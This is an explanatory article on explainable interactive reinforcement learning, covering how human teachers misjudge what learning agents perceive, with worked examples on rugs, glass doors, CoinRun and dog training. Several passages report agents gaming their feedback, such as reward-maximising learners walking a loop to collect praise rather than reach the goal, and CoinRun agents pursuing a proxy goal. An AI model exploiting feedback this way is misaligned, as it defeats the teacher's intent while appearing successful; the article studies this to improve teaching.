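# Explainable interactive reinforcement learning: making an agent's view of its world clear to its human teacher

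## Interactive reinforcement learning and the teacher's problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, meaning a program or robot that chooses actions, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In interactive reinforcement learning, a human teacher guides the agent as it learns. The teacher may rate what the agent does, suggest an action, choose the better of two attempts or demonstrate the task. Researchers use this approach when trial and error alone would be too slow or costly, or when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. Explainable interactive reinforcement learning adds methods meant to show the teacher what the agent perceives and why it acts as it does, because researchers expect better-informed teachers to give better feedback.

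### A cleaning robot

In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) simulated a cleaning robot on an 8 × 8 grid with two patches of dirt, some vases and an exit. The robot earns 0.5 for each patch it cleans and 1 for reaching the exit, and loses 1 for breaking a vase. In reinforcement learning, these numbers are called rewards, and the robot's moves from cell to cell are called actions.

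The state is the full condition of the environment at a moment, whether or not anyone observes it. Here it consists of the robot's cell and whether each patch is clean, which makes 64 × 2 × 2 = 256 possible states. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent through its sensors or the teacher through eyes or a screen. In the toy world, the robot receives the whole state. A robot in a real house receives much less. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that has only camera images and sensor readings. An agent uses such inputs to compute a state representation, an internal description made up of features such as the distance to the nearest wall. The policy is the rule that maps this description to an action.

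A Q-value is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. Later rewards count for less; in this simulation, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95. Suppose the exit is two moves to the robot's right, the last dirty patch is one move to its left, and the current policy is to head straight for the exit. If the robot moves right, it earns the exit reward of 1 on its second move, so the Q-value is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. If it moves left, it earns 0.5 at once and is then three moves from the exit, so the Q-value is 0.5 + 0.95³ ≈ 1.36, which makes left the better choice by about 0.41.

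The robot starts with guesses at these figures. After each move, it shifts its guess for that move a tenth of the way towards the sum of the reward it has just received and the discounted Q-value of the best next action. If every guess starts at zero, the first arrival at the exit raises the Q-value of the final move to 0.1 and changes nothing else. On the next attempt the robot will wander much as before, and a spectator would have little reason to think it had learned anything.

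### Once round the teaching loop

The agent acts, the teacher watches and responds, the agent updates its policy or its estimates, and the cycle repeats. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual delay in the teacher's response at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot in that study chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had taken another 6 to 24 actions by the time a rating arrived. The learner therefore has to estimate which action the teacher was rating.

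The simplest input is a rating, which the teacher gives by pressing a button for good or bad, or by choosing a number on a scale. The obvious way to use ratings is as extra reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise, but the agent may then find a loop of behaviour that keeps earning praise without finishing the task, a failure that MacGlashan and colleagues note in earlier experiments. Two well-known algorithms interpret ratings differently.

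In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) treat the teacher's feedback as a complete judgment of what the agent has just done. Their TAMER agent learns to predict the rating that the teacher would give to each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It does not look further ahead, because Knox and Stone assume that the teacher's rating already takes later consequences into account. Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines on average, when the rival learning methods had barely begun to improve. Given thousands of games, the best of those methods went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines. The trainers watched the game on a screen, while the agent worked from numerical features of the board, and nobody told the trainers what those features were.

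COACH, an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, treats a rating as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than what the agent usually does under its current policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), expresses this comparison mathematically, where V(s) is the expected reward from following the policy. COACH replaces the advantage in a standard update with the teacher's rating, so approval makes the action more likely in that state and disapproval makes it less likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, gives the direction of the update as ∇ log π(a|s) · f, where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of the action and f is a rating of −1, 0 or 1. For the cleaning robot that always heads for the exit, moving left has an advantage of 0.41. Once the robot usually moves left there, the advantage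 is zero, and a teacher who rates in this way will have stopped praising it.

People seem to rate an action by comparing it with what they think the agent normally does. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog with a slider that ran from −50 to 50. In the third run, every participant saw the dog take the same first step from the same state, on a safe but roundabout route. Those who had watched the dog behave badly in the first two runs gave the step 9.8 on average, while those who had seen it take the roundabout route gave −18.3 and those who had seen it take the best route gave −10.8. Teachers can be wrong about what the agent normally does, because they estimate its policy from its behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers would need to "peer inside" the learner to supply the exact quantity that COACH calls for.

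With action advice, the teacher names the action to take, and the agent takes it and continues learning as usual. Because nobody can advise at every step, some learners also train a second policy to imitate the teacher and give advice in new situations. *CueLearner* (2025) describes this approach as more scalable than using the human input directly. Advice requires more knowledge from the teacher than a rating does, because the teacher has to know the right action, not just recognise a wrong one.

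Giving preferences demands less of the teacher, who watches two or more stretches of behaviour and picks the best. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) reports that people find this easier than scoring each stretch on an absolute scale. The learner uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that assigns higher reward to the behaviour the teacher preferred, and then trains its policy to maximise that reward. Developers of language models use the same procedure.

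A teacher gives demonstrations by performing the task, either by remote control or by guiding a robot's arm. The learner can copy them by fitting a policy that takes the teacher's action in each recorded state, or infer a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour a good choice. Some tasks are too hard for most people to demonstrate. Knox and Stone give the example of flying a helicopter, which few people can do, though many could tell a good flight from a bad one.

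The agent links every form of teacher input to its own description of the situation. When the teacher rates what they saw, the agent applies that rating to what its features recorded.

### Where the teacher goes wrong

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, note that people may give an agent incorrect feedback because they find it hard to work out how it represents its environment. That representation depends on the agent's sensors and on how it interprets their signals. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi suggest that a more transparent agent could help teachers find better ways to teach it and help users debug it. Someone who can tell why the agent made a certain decision in a certain state can look for errors and unwanted bias.

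The survey argues for this link between hidden representations and bad feedback but doesn't test it. One example comes from *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, in which Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to teach a robot called Nexi how to behave towards an object that the trainer could carry around the room, for instance to approach it or keep a polite distance. Nexi's representation had two features, the distance and direction of the object, whose position came from motion-capture cameras. When the trainer took the object out of the cameras' range, the robot kept using its last recorded position. Suppose the trainer is teaching Nexi to approach the object, which was last recorded one metre ahead but is now behind the robot. Nexi moves forward, and the trainer sees it moving away from the object and presses the button for disapproval. TAMER then stores negative feedback for moving forward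 when the object is one metre ahead, although that is what the trainer wants Nexi to do.

Nearly all of Nexi's failed training sessions happened because the trainer was mistaken about what was happening, most often because the cameras had lost the object and the trainer hadn't noticed. Another cause was the delay before the robot visibly moved after changing its action, which meant that ratings could be applied to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and they made each action last long enough for the trainer to see and judge it. Their case study had a single trainer and no count of failures, so it cannot show how common such errors are. But the trainer was Knox, who had helped to invent the algorithm, and a layperson would probably not have found the fault more easily.

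Teaching can succeed even when the teacher cannot see what the agent perceives. MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes, although the trainer could not see the image features on which the robot acted. The trainer was again one of the researchers, who had built the features by hand around a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder, the two objects that all five behaviours concerned. The features therefore tracked what the trainer was judging by. Much of the danger seems to lie in the difference between the agent's description of the world and the teacher's, and a teacher who cannot see the agent's description has no direct way to measure that difference.

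Teachers can also misjudge what the agent has learned. Hilpert and colleagues analyzed 816 statements by people who had watched reinforcement learning agents and found that observers tend to equate learning with visible success. A typical comment was "The robot is not learning here at all." A teacher who believes this may tell the agent to try something else just as its Q-values are beginning to improve.

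Arzate Cruz and Igarashi listed explainable interactive reinforcement learning among the field's open challenges. They cited only four references for it, two of which are the same article entered twice and one of which is a general survey of explainable AI. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) documents the many methods developed since, but work on the teacher's side has grown more slowly. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid more attention to how agents can learn from users' feedback than to whether users can tell that their feedback improved the policy.

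### Two directions of explanation

In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) describe how explanation can help people in each of four phases of building an agent. In development, it shows developers the effect of their design choices. In learning, it shows trainers the current policy and the effect of their guidance. In evaluation, it shows evaluators what the agent has learned, and in deployment, it shows users whether they can rely on the agent. For the learning phase, they argue, much as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi do, that trainers can give better feedback if they understand how the agent perceives the world, and they find few explanation methods suited to giving trainers that understanding.

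In explainable interactive reinforcement learning, the agent gives explanations to its human teacher. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, already called for such explanations, which they termed transparency, with gesture, gaze and hesitation as the signals. An explanation has to be accurate about the agent and simple enough for a person to follow, but Metz and colleagues point out that filtering it for simplicity makes it less accurate.

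A teacher's explanations give an agent richer feedback than a reward alone. A cleaning robot that receives only a −1 has to find out whether the fault was breaking a vase or passing by dirt, unless the teacher gives the reason. Retzlaff and colleagues describe systems in which trainers mark the parts of an image that matter, or tell the agent in what other state the same action would have been right. The agent also needs to explain itself to the teacher, who can hardly correct its reasons without some view of them. Retzlaff and colleagues recommend two-way explanation from the learning phase onwards, but they acknowledge that the technique is at an early stage and will sometimes be too technically complex to use.

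## What an agent's state contains and why watching does not reveal it

An agent can explain itself only in terms of what it records. Sensors take readings, software cleans them, and the agent computes features from them, which it may combine with a record of the past. The policy then turns the result into an action. These steps lose information and can introduce errors that a person in the same room would never make. A person watching the agent can see the room and the action, but not the steps between them.

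### From a dark rug to a wrong turn

Robot vacuums have drop sensors on their undersides that keep them from falling down stairs by shining infrared light at the floor and measuring how much comes back. Ben Kehoe, a scientist at iRobot, explained in The Verge's *Need to trap a Roomba?* (2021) that reflected light means floor and no reflected light means a cliff. A dark rug absorbs the light, so the robot turns back at the rug's edge as it would at the top of a staircase. Ecovacs' *Will my DEEBOT work on dark or black surface?* (2020) warns owners that no adjustment will correct this, and Roborock's *Why does robot cleanner refuse to clean the dark carpet?* asks them to forgive the drawback. Kehoe said that iRobot's newer models no longer have the problem, though it took the company years to make the sensor reliable without making it expensive.

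Someone standing nearby sees a flat black rug, but the robot's drop sensor measures only the strength of the reflected light, which may be much the same for the rug as for the stairs. This is aliasing, in which two different states produce the same observation.

Preprocessing can discard more information. The documentation of *RoombaJSSC*, a software library for controlling Roombas, lists both a signal strength and a yes-or-no value for the cliff sensors. Suppose the signal is 2,000 over pale tiles, 60 over the rug and 10 over the stairs, and the software reports a cliff whenever the signal falls below 100. The yes-or-no value is then the same for the rug and the stairs, so a robot that acts on this value alone cannot tell them apart, even though their signal strengths differ.

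Drop sensors of this kind trigger a fixed rule. A robot with the same sensors and a camera could instead learn its behaviour by reinforcement learning, using a neural network to compute its features. Each unit in the network adds up its inputs, with more weight on some than on others, and training adjusts the weights to improve the robot's predictions or actions. Nobody programs the network to form a feature for rugs. If the only dark areas in the training house were stairwells, a unit that responds to darkness would work as well as one that responds to depth. The robot could then end up with one feature for "dark" and "dangerous", while the person looking at the rug sees something that belongs on a floor and needs vacuuming.

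How long the error lasts can depend on the robot's memory. A robot that acts only on its latest readings may back away from the rug, turn, and meet it again from another side. A robot that keeps a map may mark the rug as a hole and avoid that spot permanently, even after the owner replaces the rug with a pale one.

The cleaning robot on the 8 × 8 grid shows how much can depend on memory. Its 256 states include whether each of the two patches is still dirty. Suppose it could sense dirt only in its own cell. Each of the 62 cells without a patch would then give it one possible observation, however many patches remained dirty, and each of the two cells with a patch would give it two. That makes 62 + 4 = 66 observations for 256 states. Halfway between a patch and the exit, the robot could not tell whether to turn back unless it kept a record of what it had cleaned, although a person who had watched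 from the start would know.

The policy then reduces whatever is left to an action. If the robot can move in four directions, a single move conveys at most two bits, but identifying one of 256 states takes eight. Many different representations must therefore lead to the same move. When the robot turns away from the rug, an observer can't tell from the turn whether the robot registered a drop, bumped into something or was heading for its charger. A long run of moves conveys more, but only about differences that affect what the policy does.

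### Different sensors, features and memories

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) offers notation that helps separate the ways a teacher and an agent can differ. When the world is in state s, the robot observes o_R through its sensors and the human teacher observes o_H through eyes and ears. Each uses a history of these observations to compute a representation meant to hold what matters for the task, φ_R(o_R) for the robot and φ_H(o_H) for the teacher. The teacher's feedback depends on φ_H(o_H), but the learning algorithm interprets it as if it depended on φ_R(o_R).

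When the sensors differ, o_R and o_H differ even before the agent or the teacher interprets them. This happened with the dark rug and with Nexi, whose cameras could lose an object that the trainer was still holding. Designers can sometimes fix this difference with a better sensor, or warn the teacher about it, as Knox and colleagues did with their alarm.

Teacher and agent can also receive the same picture and extract different features from it. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge when they look at a game. They built a browser game in which the player must climb ladders and avoid spikes and a pink enemy to fetch a key and reach a door. They then redrew the game to hide particular clues, without changing the layout, rules or reward. Each version had 120 players, who were told nothing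 about the goal.

| What the players saw | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that resembled platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
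| All these visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players had evidently been using the pictures to work out what the game would reward.

Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a reinforcement learning agent that started with no such knowledge. It needed about 4 million actions to solve a game that people finished in about 3,000. Drawing objects as plain blocks, adding decoys and disguising the empty space made no significant difference to its performance. The agent slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, needing nearly twice as many actions. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole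 image and so tends to treat similar shapes alike.

The agent's results are averages over five successful runs per version, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. To an agent that starts with no prior learning, a key is just a patch of pixels until it turns out to affect the reward. A teacher who watches the agent walk past the key will think it ignored a key, but the agent's features may not represent a key at all. An agent built on a network that had already learned from human pictures and text would presumably share more of people's expectations.

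People can also be wrong about where the reward is. In another of these games, 30 people steered a robot figure straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed the rewards hidden in the empty space around her. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

Representation mismatch is a difference between the features the teacher judges by and those the agent can use. Bobu and colleagues call it representation misalignment, and define alignment as:

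ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

Here F is a linear translation from the robot's features to the person's. The first term sums the squared errors of the best such translation over all sequences of states. The second term penalizes each of the robot's dim(Φ_R) features by λ to discourage irrelevant ones. Higher values mean better alignment.

Suppose a teacher judges by two features, whether there is a drop and whether there is a rug. The pale floor is (0, 0), the stairs are (1, 0) and the dark rug is (0, 1). The robot has a single feature, "no reflection", which is 0 on the pale floor and 1 at both the stairs and the rug. The best translation of that 1 is (½, ½), which leaves a squared error of ½ at the stairs and ½ at the rug, so the alignment is −1 − λ. If an engineer adds a feature that is 1 only on textiles, the translation becomes exact, because "rug"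 equals the new feature and "drop" equals "no reflection" minus the new feature. The alignment is now −2λ, which is better if λ is less than 1.

The definition allows only linear translations because a robot has to learn the translation from a person. A camera image may contain everything the teacher cares about, but extracting it can take a complicated function, and fitting that function would require many labelled examples. The measure also requires the person's own features, which nobody can read directly. Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and found only a few that measured alignment. In one of these, features that a person taught the robot one at a time had a third of the alignment error of the raw input, but noisy versions of those features did no better than the raw input.

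A teacher and an agent can have different memories even when their sensors and features match. In the virtual dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, people gave different ratings to the same step from the same state because they had watched the dog do different things in earlier runs. The teachers remembered those runs, but a learner that acts only on its current observation has no record of them. An agent's memory can also include something the teacher never saw. If a robot's map still shows a chair that someone removed before the teacher came in, the teacher will see the robot detour around empty space for no apparent reason.

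### A coin at the end of the level

A teacher may not be able to work out an agent's features by watching it, even for a long time. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

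Let R be a reward for touching the coin and R′ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels, the two come at the same moment, so an agent that pursues R and one that pursues R′ behave alike. Langosco and colleagues express what an observer may conclude from a run τ as

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R),

where η(R) is how plausible the observer found the goal beforehand and p(τ | R) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to produce the run. Suppose a teacher thinks at first that the agent is nine times as likely to be after the coin as after the end of the level, since coins in games are usually there to be collected. Both goals make every training run equally likely, so after a thousand flawless runs the odds are still nine to one.

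Moving the coin helps the teacher judge whether the agent seeks the coin or simply runs right. Suppose a coin-seeker would miss a randomly placed coin one time in twenty, and an agent that simply runs right would miss it nine times in twenty. A miss is then nine times as likely from the second agent, so a single miss lowers the teacher's odds that the agent is a coin-seeker from nine to one to even. A second miss makes them nine to one against. A success shifts the odds much less, because a coin-seeker is only about 1.7 times as likely to produce one (0.95 ÷ 0.55).

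In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right did not seek the coin when it was moved, and kept moving to the right, past it. A teacher who looked only at the success rate could easily miss this. The agent still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, so it might seem to be seeking the coin and sometimes failing. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the difference of 3.63 percentage points could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

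An agent that goes to the end of the level might be heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it did so all 114 times it got there. But its value estimate, which is its prediction of future reward, was highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether there was a coin. Training had tied the policy to moving right and the value estimate to the wall. A teacher who could see the value estimate would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

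None of this shows whether the agent had a feature for coins. It would run past the coin if it had no such feature, or if it had one that its policy did not use.

The ambiguity can also lie in an object's appearance. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A teacher who thought the task was "go to the line" would have seen nothing wrong during training, just as an observer could have missed that a Pong-playing agent was following its opponent's paddle.

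More varied training can break such ties, and sometimes a little variation is enough. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in the level at test time. However, in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region in which the cheese could appear was quite large. Someone also has to think of varying the right thing, and a teacher who is sure the agent is pursuing the coin has little reason to move it.

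### What people infer from watching

Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, asked people directly what they thought was happening inside a learning agent. In their first study, nine people watched videos of a Q-learning agent crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice. They thought aloud and then answered questions such as what was going on in the agent's "brain". They produced 264 statements, of which 127 fell into four themes:

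- the agent's decision making (50 statements)
- its knowledge (36)
- its goals (23)
- its ways of learning (18)

One inference was that the agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. The mistake is understandable because a fall ends the attempt, so an agent trying only to reach the exit will also learn to avoid the holes. The two goals would lead to different routes if the shortest route ran along the edge of a hole and a longer one stayed well away from it. A cautious agent would take the longer route, while one that earned more by arriving sooner would take the shorter route, provided that it never slipped.

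For a second, preregistered study, Hilpert and colleagues recruited 35 people online and excluded one for inattentive answers. The remaining 34 watched six clips, three of a simulated cleaning robot and three of a simulated arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table. Each set of three ran from early to late in training. After each clip, participants answered one open question on each of the four themes, giving 816 responses (34 × 6 × 4). The researchers extracted 1,105 separate statements from them.

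The researchers described each robot's objectives and rewards before showing the clips. In 55 statements, viewers still credited the robots with goals about how to do the job, such as working efficiently or placing the medicine "safely" for the patient. Some of these goals have a basis in the reward, since an agent that discounts later rewards does better if it finishes quickly. But the arm's reward depended only on distances and on delivering the box to the target, and included nothing about a patient.

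Participants also attributed much thought to the robots. In 90 statements, they described the robots as choosing actions based on expected outcomes. This is partly right for the cleaning robot, whose Q-values estimate future reward, but some of these statements also described planning and systematic exploration. Another 27 statements described learning by reasoning or memory. One participant suggested that the robot had "split the room into four quadrants" and learned where the obstacles were in each. The cleaning robot learned by updating a table with a number for each action in each state, and this table does not group cells into quadrants. Only eight answers explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning mechanisms.

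The participants' ratings of how much each robot had learned closely followed the actual learning curves. Those curves showed the reward the robots collected, which depends largely on visible success, so the result is consistent with the finding that people equate learning with success. It provides little evidence about whether the participants could tell what the robots had represented.

The wording of the questions probably encouraged some of the answers. A person asked "What goals do you think the robot has?" will tend to name one, and people said it had none in only four statements. Hilpert and colleagues also did not check whether independent coders would sort the statements the same way, and they did not compare people's inferences with the agents' internal representations. The goals people attributed to the robot are easier to assess because the researchers knew the rewards.

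### Praise as a message

People also make assumptions about what a learner does with their feedback. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compared two kinds of learner that a teacher might have in mind. A reward-maximising learner treats praise as something to collect, and chooses actions by the total it expects over time. An action-signalling learner treats praise as evidence about which policy the teacher wants. It starts with a probability for each possible target policy π* and updates it after a history h of actions and feedback:

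P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) · ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

The last factor is the probability that a teacher who wanted π* would give feedback fᵢ to action aᵢ in state sᵢ. Praise raises the probability of policies that include the action, and punishment lowers it. Once the learner has worked out the policy, further praise does not change its behaviour.

The difference shows in a task with nine tiles in a square. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left and must walk up two tiles and then right two tiles to a house in the top right corner. The other four tiles, at the bottom right, are a garden it must not enter. Suppose a teacher gives +0.5 for each correct step, +1 for entering the house and −0.5 for each wrong step. The direct route earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 and ends the day. The dog can also go up, up and right, then down twice through the garden and left, back to the start. Leaving the garden is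 correct, so this loop contains four correct steps and two wrong ones, and earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. A dog that learns from the signals which steps are correct will ignore the loop. A dog that maximises praise, and doesn't discount later praise too heavily, will walk round the loop as often as it can before going home.

A loop like this, whose rewards add up to a positive total, is a positive reward cycle. A teacher who wants to provide incentives has to avoid creating one, either by praising the agent less for the intermediate steps or by punishing it more for going into the garden.

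In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 separate steps, each by a different dog, on a scale from −1 for a mild electric shock to +1 for treats. Their feedback for the six-step loop added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 produced at least one positive reward cycle. Most also said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, so they could have seen that the loop was rewarding overall.

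The participants fell mainly into two groups. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog trying to maximise praise could get more by pacing back and forth than by going home. Most of this second group had correctly described the house as the goal. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or may have assumed that the dog distinguished two types of tile, path and garden. If they assumed this, they were judging steps by a feature that the learner may not have had, because a learner that stores a separate value for each tile cannot use "path" as a category.

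In the next experiment, people trained a single dog that the researchers had programmed to improve regardless of the feedback. On the last day, the dog walked the loop. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), which first reported the experiment, found that 24 of 37 teachers still gave feedback that added up to a positive total. The teachers judged the dog's daily ability very accurately, with an average correlation of 0.95 in the later analysis. When another group watched seven days of perfect performance before the loop, the average total fell to 0.19, which is not reliably different from zero. This group gave less praise for the intermediate steps but did not stop praising them.

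The last three experiments used learners that responded to the feedback. Each had 180 participants, who taught one of six algorithms for ten game days. Four of the algorithms maximised reward and two treated feedback as signals about their actions. Participants taught every kind of learner to stay on the path. They usually got the learners that treated feedback as signals into the house as well, but the reward-maximising learners tended to keep collecting praise along the way. All six algorithms learned the task when simulated teachers praised only the final step and punished mistakes. In the first of these experiments, the reward-maximising learners that planned ahead, and so were better at exploiting the praise, were harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error alone.

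Ho and colleagues found no sign that teachers reduced their praise for intermediate steps when the learner was exploiting it. Teachers kept praising these steps even though they had ten days to watch the learner go in circles to collect the praise. In one experiment, learners that planned ahead even received slightly more of it. The pattern was similar when the researchers presented the learner as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog, and when they removed the random moves that might have obscured what it had learned.

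## When the agent sees less than the teacher

In the dog-training experiments, some learners went in circles to collect praise that their teachers had meant as a signal. Even a learner that takes feedback exactly as the teacher means it can go wrong if aliasing hides a difference that the teacher can see. The agent can then learn the wrong thing even when all the teacher's judgements are correct.

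### Two doorways and a pane of glass

For example, a robot might find its way with a range sensor, which measures distance from the light that bounces back. Clear glass lets most of the light through, so a closed glass door gives the same reading as an open doorway. The robot has to leave a room that has two doorways, one open and one blocked by a glass door. The left doorway is open 70% of the time, and the right one is open the other 30%. Going through the open doorway gives a reward of 1, and hitting the glass gives a reward of −10. The robot can also probe first, inching forward until it knows which doorway is blocked, which gives a reward of −0.1.

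The teacher can see the glass, so they rate the open doorway +1 and the closed one −1. They also rate probing −1, because it looks like a waste of time to someone who can see which way is clear.

| Action | Rating when left is open (70%) | Rating when right is open (30%) | Average rating | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | +1 | −1 | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| Go right | −1 | +1 | −0.4 | −6.7 |
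| Probe, then take the open doorway | −1 | −1 | −1 | +0.9 |

A learner like TAMER, which takes the action with the highest predicted rating, will go left. It earns −2.3 on average, whereas probing would earn 0.9. Going straight to the left doorway would be better than probing only if the doorway were open more than 99% of the time.

The robot learns the average because it has only one prediction to make. Suppose it predicts a rating h for an action a whenever it receives the observation o, and adjusts h to reduce the squared error. If f is the teacher's actual rating and f̄ its mean over all the states that produce o, the expected error is

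E[(f − h)² | o] = (h − f̄)² + Var(f | o), where f̄ = Σ P(s | o) · f(s, a).

The learner does best by setting h equal to f̄. More ratings make its estimate of f̄ more accurate but do not reduce the variance, which is 0.84 for going left. An engineer who saw this much leftover error might well blame a careless teacher. The weights P(s | o) also depend on when training took place. If the right doorway happened to be open on most training days, the same teacher would teach the robot to go right.

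The coarse scale is part of the problem, because it rates hitting the glass no worse than wasting a moment. If the teacher instead rated each action by the total reward they expected to follow, the averages would be −2.3, −6.7 and 0.9, and the robot would probe. But this works partly by luck. A teacher who can see the open doorway expects the robot to go through it next, so they would also give 0.9 to standing still for a moment, which has a reward of −0.1. The robot would then have no reason to prefer probing to standing still, and it might wait in front of the doorways indefinitely.

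Asking the teacher for preferences brings back the original mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's feedback but does not reach the model that learns from it, such as a variable that the person can observe and the AI system cannot. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model to comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to the alternatives. Suppose the teacher compares the three actions by their true reward. Going left beats both of the others on 70% of days. Probing beats going right on 70% of days and going left on 30%, and going right beats each of the others on 30%. The averages are 0.7 for left, 0.5 for probing and 0.3 for right, so the robot goes left again, although every comparison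 was correct. Comparisons record which action is better but not by how much, so the data omit the penalty of 10.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model estimate a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign that something unobserved affects the answer. In chatbot data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, their method detected the conflict between the two criteria without a label for either. At the doorways, going left is the best action on some days and the worst on others, while probing always comes second. A cautious robot with such a model might therefore probe.

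Demonstrations have the same weakness. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that a student who imitates a teacher perfectly, given what the student can observe, ends up with

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | o],

the average of what the teacher does in all the states that look like o to the student. They call this policy averaging, and the resulting difference between the two policies the imitation gap. The doorway robot would go left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time, for an average of −3.62. It would never probe, because the teacher never needed to.

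### A maze taught by remote control

Crick, Osentoski and colleagues studied this problem with human teachers in *Human and Robot Perception in Large-Scale Learning from Demonstration* (2011). They put a small wheeled robot in a maze and let people drive it over the internet. The robot had a camera, but its software used the images only to detect printed tags on the walls and to estimate the distance to each tag from its size in the image. The robot's only other input came from bump sensors, which registered collisions.

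*Crowdsourcing for closed-loop control*, by Osentoski, Crick and colleagues, is a shorter report that gives the details of the same experiment. The 132 participants provided 276 demonstrations. Some drove the robot using live video from its camera. Others saw only a blue shape for each tag the robot had detected, placed where the tag appeared in the robot's field of view. Both displays flashed red when the robot hit something and came with a map of the maze showing where the tags were.

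Among people who completed the maze, those with video took 16.03 seconds (36.3%) less on average than those who saw only the tags. People with video also hit walls more than twice as often, with 1.15 crashes per demonstration against 0.45. The researchers suggest that they had less time to react at higher speed, and that the video may have lagged because it needed more bandwidth.

The researchers then trained the robot on different fractions of each group's demonstrations, using a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the robot's readings that ends in an action. A run counted as a success if the robot came to a stop facing the last tag and less than 0.4 metres from it. Over 1,320 runs, the robot learned faster from the people who had seen only the tags, and the difference was greatest when it had few examples. It also did better with their data in 900 runs through a second maze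 with the same sequence of tags and turns but different angles and lengths.

Policy averaging may explain this. A driver with video can start a turn when they see where a wall ends. The robot records that turn with a tag reading, which may be much the same as the reading a moment earlier, when the driver was going straight. A driver who sees only the tags has to use them to decide when to turn, so the robot has the information behind that decision.

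The experiment doesn't prove that this was the only cause. The video group's demonstrations also contained more crashes, and a robot may learn less from bad driving regardless of what the driver could see. The tag group's view also didn't match the robot's exactly, since they had a map and the robot did not. Still, the robot learned less from the group that got through the maze faster, so a teacher's own performance is a poor guide to how much a robot will learn from them.

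### Experts who know too much

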